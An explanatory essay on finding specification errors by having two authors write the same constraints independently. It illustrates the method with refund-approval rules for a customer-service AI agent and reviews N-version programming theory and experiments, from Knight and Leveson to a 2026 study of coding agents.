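# Shared vocabulary or independent authors when two specifications are compared

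## What two separately written specifications can reveal

A specification is a written statement of what a system must do, may do and must not do. A constraint is a rule in the specification that requires or forbids an action in stated situations. One way to find mistakes in a specification is to have two people or teams write the same set of constraints separately and then compare the texts. If the texts treat a situation differently, one author may have made a mistake, or their shared instructions may have left the situation open.

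Two authors who each choose their own terms will produce texts that seem to differ even where the rules are the same. The organiser can prevent much of this by fixing a shared vocabulary before anyone starts to write. This may be a simple glossary, a controlled language (a restricted form of ordinary language with fixed words and sentence patterns), or a signature (a list of names, with their types, from which authors may build formal statements). A signature might contain the name "amount", for example, which stands for a number of dollars attached to each refund. The signature determines what the authors can talk about, but not which statements are true. The drawback of any shared vocabulary is that both authors are likely to omit whatever it omits.

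### Origin

Checking work by doing it twice is much older than software. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, traces the idea to Dionysius Lardner's article on Charles Babbage's calculating engine, published in the *Edinburgh Review* in July 1834. Lardner recommended giving the same computation to "separate and independent computers" (then a word for people who calculate). He thought the check "still more decisive if they make their computations by different methods". Babbage wrote in 1837 that one could arrange a complicated formula in two or more distinct ways, make a set of cards for each, and run every set with the same constants. If the results agreed, he thought, one could be "quite secure of the accuracy of them all". He was too confident, because a wrong constant would go into every set of cards and produce wrong results that agree.

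In early 1975 Avizienis began work at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) on "redundant programming", which he renamed N-version programming within two years. Several teams, kept apart from one another, each write a program, called a version, from the same specification. Other software then compares the versions' outputs or takes a vote among them. The UCLA group conjectured that separate work would greatly reduce the chance of identical faults in two versions, but in later experiments, versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

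In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from a single specification. Avizienis warned that inconsistencies, ambiguities and omissions in that specification are likely to lead otherwise independent teams to related faults. He therefore suggested that two authors write the specification independently, in two formal languages, and test the results by comparing them. He predicted that this would make specifications more dependable than existing methods could. However, he could point to only two projects that had tried more than one specification for the same user requirements, and in one of them the specifications "were derived together".

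Bishop (1995) was less hopeful in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, calling the routine value of diverse specifications "less obvious", in part because the two might not be equivalent. This objection is serious for an engineer who needs several programs to do the same job, but much weaker for someone looking for mistakes, since the comparison is meant to find places where the specifications are not equivalent. Most of the evidence about separate authors still comes from programs. Applying it to specifications is an inference, but it seems reasonable because programmers and specification authors both have to read someone else's instructions and decide the cases those instructions leave open.

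### Why one text is not enough

Some flaws in a specification are easier to find by reading it than others. *Object-oriented requirements* (2019) recounts Bertrand Meyer's classification of recurring flaws in requirements documents, which includes contradiction, where two passages define a feature incompatibly; ambiguity, where a passage allows at least two readings; and silence, where no passage covers a feature of the problem. A patient reader can find a contradiction because both passages are on the page. Silence is harder to find because there is no text about the missing feature, and writers often miss ambiguity because they usually have only one reading in mind. A second author helps with silence if he or she happens to think of the missing case, and with ambiguity if he or she happens to read the instructions the other way.

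Bishop describes the Project on Diverse Software, in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a program for a simple nuclear reactor protection system. When the project ran the finished programs against each other, every fault it found came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements specification. Five of the faults occurred in only one program because the programmers had read the specification differently. Two others occurred in two programs, and comparing only the two programs that shared a fault would not have revealed it.

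Writing a second specification can also expose mistakes before anyone compares it with the first, because the writer has to ask questions. *Formal Modeling in a Commercial Setting* describes how researchers rewrote the specifications of some voice-service components at Nortel, a telecommunications company, in a formal notation. They found errors that a series of manual inspections by Nortel's engineers had missed. The specification of a password check omitted whether the voice prompts could be interrupted and how long the timeouts lasted, and it was unclear what should happen when an administrator set two passwords to be the same. The researchers estimated that understanding the original text and asking the engineers about it took as much time as the formalization.

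It is not obvious what brings errors to light in cases like this. *Formalism of Requirements for Safety-Critical Software* (2014) lists five competing explanations for the errors people find when they formalize requirements: the precision of the notation, the act of restating the requirements, the expertise of the people involved, their effort, and their automated tools. The answer matters to anyone considering paying for a second author. If restating or effort explains most of the benefit, the first author could get much of it by rewriting their own text. However, the first author cannot easily supply a different reading of the same instructions.

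### The refund rule

Suppose that a company runs a customer-service AI agent and gives two authors this instruction: the agent must not issue a refund of 500 dollars or more without a manager's approval. Author A writes a constraint about the amount of each refund. Author B writes one about the total refunded on an order. For a refund *r*, let *a*(*r*) be its amount, and let *T*(*r*) be the total refunded on the same order up to and including *r*. The two constraints are then:

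- **Author A:** if *a*(*r*) ≥ 500, the agent must not issue *r* without approval.
- **Author B:** if *T*(*r*) ≥ 500, the agent must not issue *r* without approval.

The total is never smaller than the latest refund, so B's rule forbids everything that A's rule forbids. The rules differ only on unapproved refunds for which *a*(*r*) < 500 ≤ *T*(*r*). For example, if one order receives two refunds of 300 dollars, both rules allow the first without approval. The second brings the total to 600 dollars, so B's rule requires approval for it but A's rule does not.

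Which rule is right depends on what the company wants, and the comparison cannot settle that. If the company wants a manager to look at every large payout, A's rule is inadequate, because anyone can avoid review by splitting the refund. If it only wants a check on large single refunds, B's rule is too strict, because a 20-dollar refund would need a manager's approval on any order that had already had 490 dollars refunded. Both rules may be wrong, for instance if the company cares about the total per customer. Without the second specification, perhaps nobody would have asked the company what it wants.

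Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells software that checks the actions of AI agents against written rules of this kind. One example in AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* allows an agent to process refunds of less than 500 dollars. The advice there comes close to a controlled language, since it asks for sentences that name who may act, what they may do and under what conditions. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes a counterpart to the split refund, in which an agent places a series of orders, each below the approval threshold, while nothing tracks the total against the budget.

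### Fixing the terms or leaving them open

Now suppose the organiser gives both authors a signature with only two names, "amount of this refund" and "approved". Author B can no longer write a rule about the order, because the signature has no name for an order and no way to add up earlier refunds. Both authors therefore write A's rule, the comparison shows no differences, and the split refund goes through. B might think of the total and complain that the vocabulary cannot express it, but an author working from the list of names has little reason to think of anything that is not on it.

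This can happen without anyone deciding to leave the total out. AWS explains that its software generates the vocabulary from the descriptions of the agent's tools and then checks that each rule refers to valid tools. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives the example of a retail bank whose refund tool takes an account, a charge identifier and an amount. The bank's written policy requires a supervisor's approval for a refund of more than 500 dollars, and the formal version tests the amount of the single refund. The bank may well want that, but if it wanted something else, the automatic check could not reveal it. AWS warns that validation does not confirm that a policy matches its author's intent.

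Rules in Cedar, the standard AWS policy language, consider only the current request, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*, so they cannot keep a running total of their own. AWS has since added Dogwood, a language with a richer vocabulary that can count or sum earlier actions. An example in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* blocks transfers once their sum over the last five minutes reaches 3,000, and a similar rule could catch the split refund. It would still miss some split refunds, because the sum covers a single session and a window of at most 24 hours. If a second refund of 300 dollars came in a new session, the total would start again from zero. Two authors who both write in Dogwood could agree on a rule about totals and both overlook this limit, even though the documentation mentions it.

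If the organiser fixes nothing, A and B write the two rules given earlier, and a comparison can reveal the difference between them. It can also turn up differences that don't matter. For example, A might take "approved" to mean that a manager has signed a ticket, while B takes it to mean that the system has logged a manager's click. In this company every approval leaves both records. Someone who compares the texts without knowing this will treat the ticket and the click as separate facts and raise a false alarm about a case that never arises, in which there is a click but no ticket, so A's rule forbids a refund of 700 dollars and B's rule allows it.

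If clicks without tickets do occur, the same difference is real, and the shared word "approved" may hide it, because a reader who sees the word in both texts may assume it means the same thing in both. The usual remedy is a bridge definition, which defines a term from one vocabulary using terms from the other, though a bridge definition can itself be wrong. A controlled language does not fully remove the problem either. *Validation of Rigorous Requirements Specifications and Document Automation with the ITLingo RSL Language* (2023) gives "Client" and "Customer" as an example of two names for one concept that can still appear in requirements written in such a language.

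### Four outcomes

For any situation that the two specifications cover, the comparison can end in one of four ways.

| Outcome | What lies behind it | Refund example | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | Both specifications treat the situation as the company intended | Both forbid an unapproved refund of 700 dollars | No difference |
| Real disagreement | The specifications treat the situation differently because of what their authors decided or got wrong | A allows the second refund of 300 dollars on one order; B requires approval | A difference |
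| Translation artifact | The mapping between the two vocabularies produces a difference that is not in the rules | The comparison treats the ticket and the click as separate facts, although every approval leaves both | A difference |
| Common error | Both specifications contain the same mistake | The company wants to stop split refunds, but both authors could write only about "amount of this refund" | No difference |

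A comparison therefore reveals both real disagreements and translation artifacts. The two look alike at first, so somebody has to examine each difference to find out which it is. This takes time, but the differences at least show where to look. An error that both specifications share looks the same as a correct agreement, so nobody has a reason to look further.

The Nortel study contains a shared error of this sort, although between a program and its tests. An implementation error remained in the voice-service components after the engineers had officially finished testing them. According to *Formal Modeling in a Commercial Setting*, the engineers' test cases came from the same incomplete specification as the program and missed the error. The researchers found it with tests they derived from their own formal model.

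Leaving the vocabulary open makes common errors less likely in the refund case, but it does not rule them out. Suppose a customer receives a refund of 300 dollars on each of two orders. A's rule allows both refunds because each is below 500 dollars, and B's rule allows them because it keeps a separate total for each order. If the company wanted a limit per customer, both specifications are wrong in the same way, even though their authors shared no terms and never spoke to each other. The instruction itself may also be wrong. Bishop notes that independent scrutiny of a specification is likely to reveal only inconsistencies, ambiguities and omissions, and that the system remains vulnerable if someone specified the wrong requirement. For example, if the company should have set the threshold at 200 dollars but the instruction gives 500, both authors will write 500.

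## Estimating what a second author will catch

Suppose two authors each treat 1 percent of situations wrongly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on only 1 percent of that 1 percent, or one situation in 10,000, and a comparison would reveal almost every mistake. This estimate fails when both authors copy a wrong threshold from their instructions. It also fails when the instructions are correct and the authors never meet, because some situations are harder than others and both authors are more likely to get those wrong.

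Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked this out for N-version programming in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Their model is about programs that receive inputs. Applying it to specifications, with situations in place of inputs, is again an inference. The mathematics stays the same, but nobody has shown that people who write specifications err in the same pattern as programmers.

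### Why authors who never meet make the same mistakes

Imagine everyone whom the organiser might hire as an author. Let *d*(*x*) be the share of these people who would treat situation *x* wrongly, which is also the chance that a randomly chosen author gets *x* wrong. Eckhardt and Lee called this function the intensity of coincident errors, and later writers call it difficulty. Let E[...] stand for the average over all situations, with common situations counting for more than rare ones. The derivation then has four steps:

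1. A randomly chosen author gets situation *x* wrong with probability *d*(*x*), so the average error rate of a single author is E[*d*].
2. The organiser picks a second author from the same group without regard to the first. In any one situation, both are wrong with probability *d*(*x*) × *d*(*x*), or *d*(*x*)².
3. Over all situations, the probability that both are wrong is the average of these squares, E[*d*²].
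4. The variance of *d*, written Var(*d*), measures how unevenly difficulty is spread. By definition it equals E[*d*²] − (E[*d*])².

Rearranging the last line gives the result:

E[*d*²] = (E[*d*])² + Var(*d*)

The term (E[*d*])² is the estimate from multiplying the two error rates. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all situations are equally difficult. Uneven difficulty therefore makes two authors fail together more often than multiplication predicts, even if they have had no contact.

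The effect can be large. If *d* is 0.01 in every situation, both authors are wrong with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If instead *d* is 0.5 in 2 percent of situations and 0 in the rest, the average error rate is still 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, but both authors are wrong with probability 0.02 × 0.5² = 0.005, fifty times as often.

An organiser usually wants to know what share of the first author's mistakes the second author will repeat. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) gives the formula for programs. If one program has failed on a randomly chosen input, the other fails on it with probability E[*d*] + Var(*d*)/E[*d*]. With even difficulty this probability is 0.01, so a second author would avoid 99 percent of the first author's mistakes. In the uneven case the variance is 0.0049 and the probability is 0.01 + 0.49 = 0.5, so the second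 author would avoid only half of them.

Littlewood and Rushby (2009), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain the result by noting that one program's failure on an input is evidence that the input is difficult, and therefore a reason to expect the other program to fail on it too. The same reasoning applies to authors. If one author has missed the split refund, it is probably easy to miss.

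Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, illustrate where *d* comes from with a toy case of five inputs and four possible programs. Each program has a probability of being the one a team writes, and *d* for an input is the total probability of the programs that fail on it. One input makes up 99 percent of use and no program fails on it, while *d* for the other four ranges from 0.1 to 0.7. A single program fails with probability 0.0058. Two separately written programs both fail with probability 0.0037, but if they failed independently, that probability would be about 0.00003. The second program is still worth having, although it removes only about a third of the failures.

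If a situation can be treated in only two ways, such as allowing an action or forbidding it, and a fraction *d* of authors would get it wrong, the two texts differ on it with probability 2*d*(1 − *d*). This probability is highest, at 0.5, when half of authors would get the situation wrong. If nine in ten would, the texts differ with probability 0.18 and share the mistake with probability 0.81. A comparison is therefore more likely to reveal a mistake that about half of authors make than one that nearly all of them make.

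Some rules allow more than two treatments, as when the agent can issue a refund, refuse it or ask a manager. Two authors can then both be wrong in different ways, and the comparison will show a difference. Eckhardt and Lee counted two programs as failing together whether or not their wrong outputs matched, so for such rules E[*d*²] is an upper limit on the errors the comparison misses.

Adding a third author helps less when difficulty is uneven. In the uneven example, all three are wrong with probability 0.02 × 0.5³ = 0.0025, so the third author only halves the number of errors that all the texts share. If difficulty were even, the third author would cut that number by a factor of a hundred. Eckhardt and Lee found a similar loss when programs vote. In one of their hypothetical cases, a single program failed on average twice in 10,000 runs. Five programs would have been enough to bring the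 failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion if their failures were independent, but with uneven difficulty it took seventeen.

### Two authors who work differently

So far both authors have come from the same group and worked in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams develop by different methods. For specifications, one author might go through the agent's actions and write a rule for each, while the other starts from a list of losses that the company wants to avoid. Each method has its own difficulty function, *dA* or *dB*, and the probability that both authors are wrong becomes:

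E[*dA* · *dB*] = E[*dA*] · E[*dB*] + Cov(*dA*, *dB*)

The covariance, Cov(*dA*, *dB*), is positive if situations that are harder than average under one method tend to be harder than average under the other, and negative if they tend to be easier. For example, an author who goes action by action may miss the split refund because each refund looks harmless. An author who starts from losses is likely to think of it, but may forget an action that has never cost the company anything. In the extreme case, *dA* is 0.02 in one half of the situations and 0 in the other half, and *dB* is the reverse. Each author still errs 1 percent of the time, but they never err together, and the covariance is −0.0001.

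An organiser should not count on a negative correlation, because Littlewood and colleagues see no way at present to justify assuming one in a real project. They report a positive correlation in data from an experiment with independently written programs. The correlation was negative in data from an experiment where researchers had planted the errors, a case they call rather contrived.

A negative covariance also offers little benefit when mistakes are rare. If each author errs 1 percent of the time, the covariance can range only from −0.0001, when they share no mistakes, to 0.0099, when they share all of them. The practical reason for using two methods is to bring a large positive covariance closer to zero.

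Using two different methods is a safe choice if two authors using method A would share as many mistakes, on average, as two authors using method B. An author using A and an author using B will then share no more mistakes than that on average, and fewer if the difficulty functions *dA* and *dB* differ. This follows because (*dA* − *dB*)² is never negative, so E[*dA* · *dB*] is at most half of E[*dA*²] + E[*dB*²]. The result may fail if the methods are not equally good. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a method very different from the best one can be so much less reliable that using the best method twice would produce fewer joint failures.

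### What a fixed vocabulary changes

A fixed vocabulary may raise *d* for both authors in the same situations. Suppose the company wants a manager to review split refunds, and half of all authors would think of the total if they could choose their own terms. Then *d* is 0.5 for the split refund, so both authors miss it with probability 0.25, and their texts differ with probability 0.5. The two-name signature described earlier has no term for the total, so under it *d* is 1 and both authors miss the split refund.

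The same vocabulary may lower *d* elsewhere. For example, a definition of "approved" might stop authors from accepting a manager's informal remark as approval. *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures* (Salako and Strigini, 2013) describes this trade-off for teams that write programs. Something the teams have in common can make each program less likely to fail, but also make the others more likely to fail if one does. Whether the result is better or worse depends on the sizes of the two effects.

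Salako and Strigini do not discuss fixed vocabularies, so applying their argument to one is an inference, though it seems a small one. They include the wording of a specification, and the clarifications a manager sends to every team, among the influences that affect all the programs at once. They also treat the blind spots of people with similar schooling and reference books as groups of inputs with high difficulty. A glossary or signature is part of the wording both authors receive, and it can create a blind spot in much the same way. The model does not give the size of this effect.

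Organisers usually can't tell in advance what a vocabulary will leave out. Suppose a vocabulary has an even chance of omitting a term needed in some situation, and an author gets that situation wrong with probability 0.9 without the term and 0.1 with it. Each author then has a 0.5 chance of being wrong. If both use the same vocabulary, they are both wrong with probability ½ × 0.9² + ½ × 0.1² = 0.41. If someone compiles a separate vocabulary for each author, with the same even chance of an omission each time, that probability falls to 0.5² = 0.25.

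Salako and Strigini prove a general version of this. If two teams work in the same way, giving each team its own random influence instead of a shared one of the same kind never raises the average rate of joint failure, as long as nothing else changes. Separate vocabularies don't meet that condition, because they also produce translation artifacts.

### An invented comparison of 10,000 situations

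The following numbers are invented to show how these effects trade off. Two specifications cover the same 10,000 situations. The authors can treat each situation in only two ways, and each author is wrong in 100 of them.

| | Separate vocabularies | Shared vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes by each author | 100 | 100 |
| Common errors | 20 | 60 |
| Real disagreements | 160 | 80 |
| Translation artifacts | 600 | 20 |
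| Differences to check | 760 | 100 |

With separate vocabularies, each author makes 80 mistakes that the other does not, which gives 160 real disagreements. A shared vocabulary halves these numbers to 40 mistakes each and 80 disagreements. If their mistakes were independent, the authors would have about one in common.

Both columns fit the Eckhardt and Lee model. If *d* is 0.2 in 500 situations and 0 in the rest, each author makes 100 mistakes on average, and they have 20 in common. If *d* is 0.6 in about 167 situations, each author still makes about 100 mistakes, but they have 60 in common. In this example, the shared vocabulary concentrates the mistakes in fewer situations without increasing the number each author makes.

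Suppose a reviewer has time to check 200 differences and takes them in random order. With separate vocabularies, 160 of the 760 differences reflect real errors, so the reviewer can expect to find 200 × 160/760, or about 42 errors. With a shared vocabulary there are 100 differences, so the reviewer checks them all, finds 80 errors and has half the time left.

A reviewer with time for more than 380 checks will find more errors with separate vocabularies. Under the shared vocabulary, a reviewer can find at most 80 errors, because the other 60 mistakes are the same in both texts. Under separate vocabularies, the reviewer reaches 80 errors after 380 checks, since 380 × 160/760 = 80, and finds 160 after checking all 760 differences.

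The company will probably use only one of the two texts, and on average half of the errors found will be in that text. If it uses author A's text, 200 checks leave about 79 of A's 100 mistakes with separate vocabularies and 60 with a shared one. A complete check leaves 20 with separate vocabularies and 60 with a shared one. The two approaches still break even at 380 checks.

### Which assumptions drive the result

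To find the break-even point for other numbers, multiply the real disagreements under the shared vocabulary by the total differences under separate vocabularies, then divide by the real disagreements under separate vocabularies. In the example this is 80 × 760/160. Changing one number at a time shows how much depends on the guesses:

| Change to the example | Checks after which separate vocabularies find more errors |
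|---|---|
| None | 380 |
| Separate vocabularies produce 100 artifacts, not 600 | 130 |
| The shared vocabulary leads to 90 common errors, not 60 | 95 |
| The shared vocabulary leads to 30 common errors, not 60 | 665 |
| The shared vocabulary leads to 20 common errors, as separate ones do | Never |

In the example, the number of artifacts matters so much because the reviewer checks them one by one in random order. In practice, a single mismatch between two terms might produce hundreds of artifacts, and a reviewer who could dismiss them as a group would reach the real disagreements much sooner. The example also assumes that the reviewer always recognises the right answer, that all errors are equally serious, and that a bad translation never hides a real disagreement. If translation does hide some, the reviewer will find fewer errors with separate vocabularies than the table suggests.

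The assumption that each author makes 100 mistakes in both cases may be the least realistic, because a good vocabulary should prevent some misunderstandings. Suppose that the shared vocabulary halves each author's mistakes to 50, and that 30 of these are made by both authors. The two texts then contain 40 real disagreements, and with separate vocabularies a reviewer would find more than that after only 190 checks. The shared vocabulary looks worse by this count, partly because there are fewer errors to find. A complete check of the shared-vocabulary texts leaves 30 mistakes in author A's text. With separate vocabularies, the reviewer would need 665 checks to bring A's original 100 mistakes down to 30. An organiser should therefore compare the errors that remain in the chosen text as well as the errors found.

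In a real comparison, the organiser can count the real disagreements and artifacts once the reviewer has checked every difference, but the number of common errors stays unknown. Measuring *d* directly would require many authors to write the same specification, and someone who knows the right answers. Littlewood and colleagues think the equivalent measurement for programs is unlikely to be possible outside experiments. Even if the organiser knew *d*, it would only be an average over many possible pairs of authors, and a particular pair might do much better or worse.

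Knowing how often each author errs is also not enough to estimate what a second author will catch. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) describe three programs that vote once a second for an hour, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any run. If their failures are independent, the chance that the vote fails during the hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, it could be anything from zero to about one in 100. Engineers often assume that physical faults in hardware are independent, because they can put components in separate cases with separate power supplies. Butler and Finelli argue that programming errors are different because they come from human reasoning, and the same is true of errors in specifications. In the invented example, two authors with 100 mistakes each could have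 anywhere from none to all 100 in common.

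## What experiments with independently written programs found

Two authors' error rates are compatible with almost any number of shared mistakes, so an organiser who wants to know the number has to count them. Most existing counts are for programs. They come from experiments in which researchers run separately written programs on the same inputs and record how often two or more fail on the same input.

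### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Most later work refers to an experiment that Knight and Leveson reported in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 points representing radar echoes. It checks fifteen conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor.

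Another group had already used a specification for this problem and found ambiguities in it, so Knight and Leveson rewrote it with those in mind. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another and answered questions by email. If a question exposed a general flaw in the specification, they sent the answer to all the students.

Each program first had to pass 200 randomly generated test cases. Every program got a different set, because a single set might have filtered the same faults out of all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th, "gold" program that had already been through several million tests. Each program produced 241 true-or-false results per input, and it counted as failing on an input if it crashed or if any result differed from the gold program's.

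Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs, and six of those never failed. However, two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, and in two of those cases eight programs failed.

Knight and Leveson then worked out how often this would happen if the programs failed independently. Let *p*1 to *p*27 be the share of inputs on which each program failed. For a single input:

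- The probability that no program fails is *P*0 = (1 − *p*1)(1 − *p*2)...(1 − *p*27).
- The probability that exactly one program fails, *P*1, is the sum of *P*0 · *pi*/(1 − *pi*) over all 27 programs.
- The probability that two or more fail is *P*more = 1 − *P*0 − *P*1.

With the failure rates in their table, *P*more comes to about 127 in a million. The standard deviation of the count is about 11, so the actual count of 1,255 is about 100 standard deviations higher than expected by chance. Knight and Leveson give this statistic, *z*, as 100.51, and a value of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 percent level. A large *z* is strong evidence that the failures are related, but it is a poor measure of how closely they are related, because it also grows with the number of inputs. The programs failed together about ten times as often as they would have by chance, which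 is a more informative measure.

Any habits shared by students at the same university would not explain the result, because all the common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed involved programs from both universities. For example, version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from California, failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, they would probably have had no failures in common.

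One of the shared faults was in testing whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 180 degrees if that point lies between the other two and zero if it lies at one end. More than one programmer checked for only one of these cases. This made one program fail on 231 inputs. Another failed on only 37 of those inputs because the rest of its code was different. Knight and Leveson blame a poor grasp of geometry, not the specification. Four programs shared a fault in comparing angles, which Knight and Leveson attribute to a poor understanding of numerical analysis, which deals with the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

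### How much a second program would have caught

The figure of 1,255 is for 27 programs, but an organiser usually has two authors. In Knight and Leveson's counts, the average program failed on 702 inputs, and the average pair failed together on 13. So when one program failed on an input, a second program chosen at random also failed on it about 2 percent of the time, compared with about 0.05 percent if failures had been independent. The failures were far from independent, but comparing two programs would still have exposed about 98 percent of the first one's failures.

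This average overstates how much a second program would usually help, because more than half of all the failures came from one poor program, version 22, which mostly failed alone. Of the inputs on which version 8 failed, a randomly chosen California program would also have failed on about 13 percent, and version 20 would have failed on all of them.

Counting faults in the code instead of failed inputs changes the result again. Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and in their preliminary analysis about half of these involved two or more programs. However, with 27 programs, a fault has many chances to recur. According to Bishop, the most widespread fault occurred in four programs. If one program had that fault, the chance that a randomly chosen second program also had it was 3/26, or about 12 percent.

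### The dispute over method

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticised the experiment in a series of papers. After nearly five years, Knight and Leveson responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, in which they quote the objections and answer them one by one.

Critics mainly objected that Knight and Leveson had used a casual process, and that the stricter method developed at UCLA would have removed most of the faults. They pointed to a UCLA experiment with six programs in six languages. Its programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. Later testing found five more faults, including one identical pair.

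Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA group had counted faults, when the question was whether programs fail on the same inputs. Dissimilar faults can make programs fail together, and many of the coincident failures in their own experiment had come from faults in seemingly unrelated parts of the code. They found no sign that anyone had tested the UCLA programs for independence. A NASA group that included Kelly ran such a test on other programs and also rejected independence.

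The critics also thought the problem too small to leave room for different solutions, since its specification was only six pages long and UCLA's was 64. Knight and Leveson replied that theirs was short because they had left out everything about how to solve the problem. The UCLA text prescribed algorithms in detail, which they thought made the six designs practically identical. They were not surprised that comparing the programs with each other turned up few identical faults. If they are right, a small number of differences can mean that the authors had little freedom rather than that they made few mistakes. No experiment had isolated this effect, so it remained a conjecture, as did the critics' claim that a stricter process helps.

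Knight and Leveson counted a group of programs as failing whenever most of its members failed. Joseph objected that a group gives a wrong result only if its members' errors are similar. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no result has also failed. That is a good answer for an anti-missile system, but when specifications are compared, such counts may exaggerate what the comparison would miss, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. The exaggeration is probably small in this experiment, because all 241 results are either true or false, and the outcome did not change when Knight and Leveson repeated the vote on each result separately.

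Others doubted that students could represent professional programmers. Knight and Leveson noted that one participant had more than ten years of professional experience, yet that participant's program still tended to fail on the same inputs as one written by a student who had none.

Knight and Leveson had the stronger case on independence, because they had tested it and their critics had not. The critics were partly right that a stricter process leaves fewer shared faults. Bishop describes a later experiment by the University of Iowa and the company Rockwell that followed the UCLA method. Its twelve programs had only two similar faults, neither of which occurred in more than two programs. After the first acceptance test, voting among three programs reduced the failure rate about thirteenfold. But the experiment also used much more testing, so the stricter process may not fully explain these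 results. Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called the matter debatable in 2005, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

Bishop suggests that what he calls error masking may also explain why the anti-missile programs failed together so often. Many of the conditions are true if any group of points has a certain property. A program that evaluates one group incorrectly will often still give the right result because another group has the property. The mistake affects the result only on inputs where no other group has the property, and these inputs are the same for every program.

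The size of this effect depends on *q*, the share of inputs on which nothing hides a mistake. Suppose two programs make internal mistakes independently with probabilities *a* and *b*. They then fail visibly with probabilities *aq* and *bq*, and both fail with probability *abq*. If their visible failures were independent, both would fail with probability only *abq*². The programs therefore fail together 1/*q* times as often as independence predicts, or 20 times as often if *q* is 0.05. Bishop thinks factors between ten and a hundred are possible for the anti-missile problem and calls it "something of a 'worst case'" in this respect.

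Specifications could mask errors in the same way. Suppose a rule forbids a refund if the customer's account is under investigation, the order is more than a year old, or the amount is too large. A wrong limit on the amount affects the outcome only when the other two conditions don't already forbid the refund. If one author gets the amount limit wrong and another gets the age limit wrong, their visible errors would tend to occur in the same few situations.

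### Twenty programs for an aircraft sensor

NASA sponsored a larger experiment to produce highly reliable aerospace programs for research on N-version programming. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues describe 20 programs that 60 programmers from four universities developed and certified. Each program reads signals from an aircraft's accelerometers, works out which sensors have failed, and estimates the acceleration from the rest.

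The programs went through three rounds of tests. The first had 75 test cases. The second, called certification, had about 1,200, and new programmers corrected the faults it revealed. The third had more than 900,000. *Software Reliability Through Fault-Avoidance and Fault-Tolerance* (Vouk and McAllister, 1990) reports that fewer than 20 percent of the faults found in the last two rounds occurred in more than one program. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* gives a separate count of 61 distinct faults, seven of which were similar across programs. Only two of the seven were difficult, and ambiguities in the specification caused both.

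Vouk and McAllister sorted the 26 similar faults by cause, counting variants separately. Communication errors, such as ambiguous or unclear passages in the specification, were the main cause of 5 faults. Gaps in the programmers' knowledge were the main cause of 10, and incomplete analysis of the problem was the main cause of 11. Communication errors were a main or contributing cause of 11 of the 26.

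Fewer faults came mainly from the specification's text, but the most widespread one did. Fifteen of the 20 programs left out certain values for a sensor that had already failed when the program received its data. Vouk and McAllister trace this to unclear wording and the programmers' unfamiliarity with the subject. A programmer who made this mistake and was paired at random with another would have had a 14 in 19 chance (about 74 percent) of being paired with someone who had made it too. Clear wording did not always prevent mistakes. The specification explicitly told programmers to keep only 12 bits of each input, but 11 of the programs did not do this correctly.

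Different faults sometimes led to the same wrong answer. One output only indicates whether the system is working, and on some inputs eight programs gave the same wrong answer for it, although no fault was common to all eight. The same could happen with specifications that only allow or forbid an action. One author might allow a refund because of a wrong threshold and the other because of a wrong definition of "approved", and comparing their verdicts would show no difference.

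Voting made the NASA programs more reliable, but accounts differ on how much. Bishop writes that three programs voting together failed only about four times less often than a single program. Knight and Leveson's reply gives failure probabilities of 0.006 for a single program and 0.0002 for three, a thirtyfold reduction. Neither source gives a reason for the discrepancy, though Bishop says his figure comes from a statistically unbiased estimate. If three programs each failed independently with probability 0.006, voting would reduce the failure probability about 56-fold.

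Comparison was more effective for finding faults. Vouk and McAllister estimate that comparing the outputs of two or three of the programs could have revealed more than 80 percent of the roughly 80 faults. The remaining faults consistently produced the same wrong answer in two or more programs, so finding them would have required more versions.

### Programs written by AI agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the original experiment forty years later with AI agents in place of students. They gave Knight and Leveson's specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, language model and programming language, using five tools (such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex), 23 models and three languages. Twelve combinations did not produce the required program, and 48 produced one that passed a test of 200 cases. On a million random inputs, two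 or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

The most common mistake concerned the condition about points in a circle. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, a program should find the smallest circle that encloses them. Many programs instead calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points. The two circles are the same if the points form a triangle with no angle greater than 90 degrees, but otherwise the circumcircle is larger, sometimes much larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. A program that uses the circumcircle would wrongly report that they do not fit inside a circle of radius 6.

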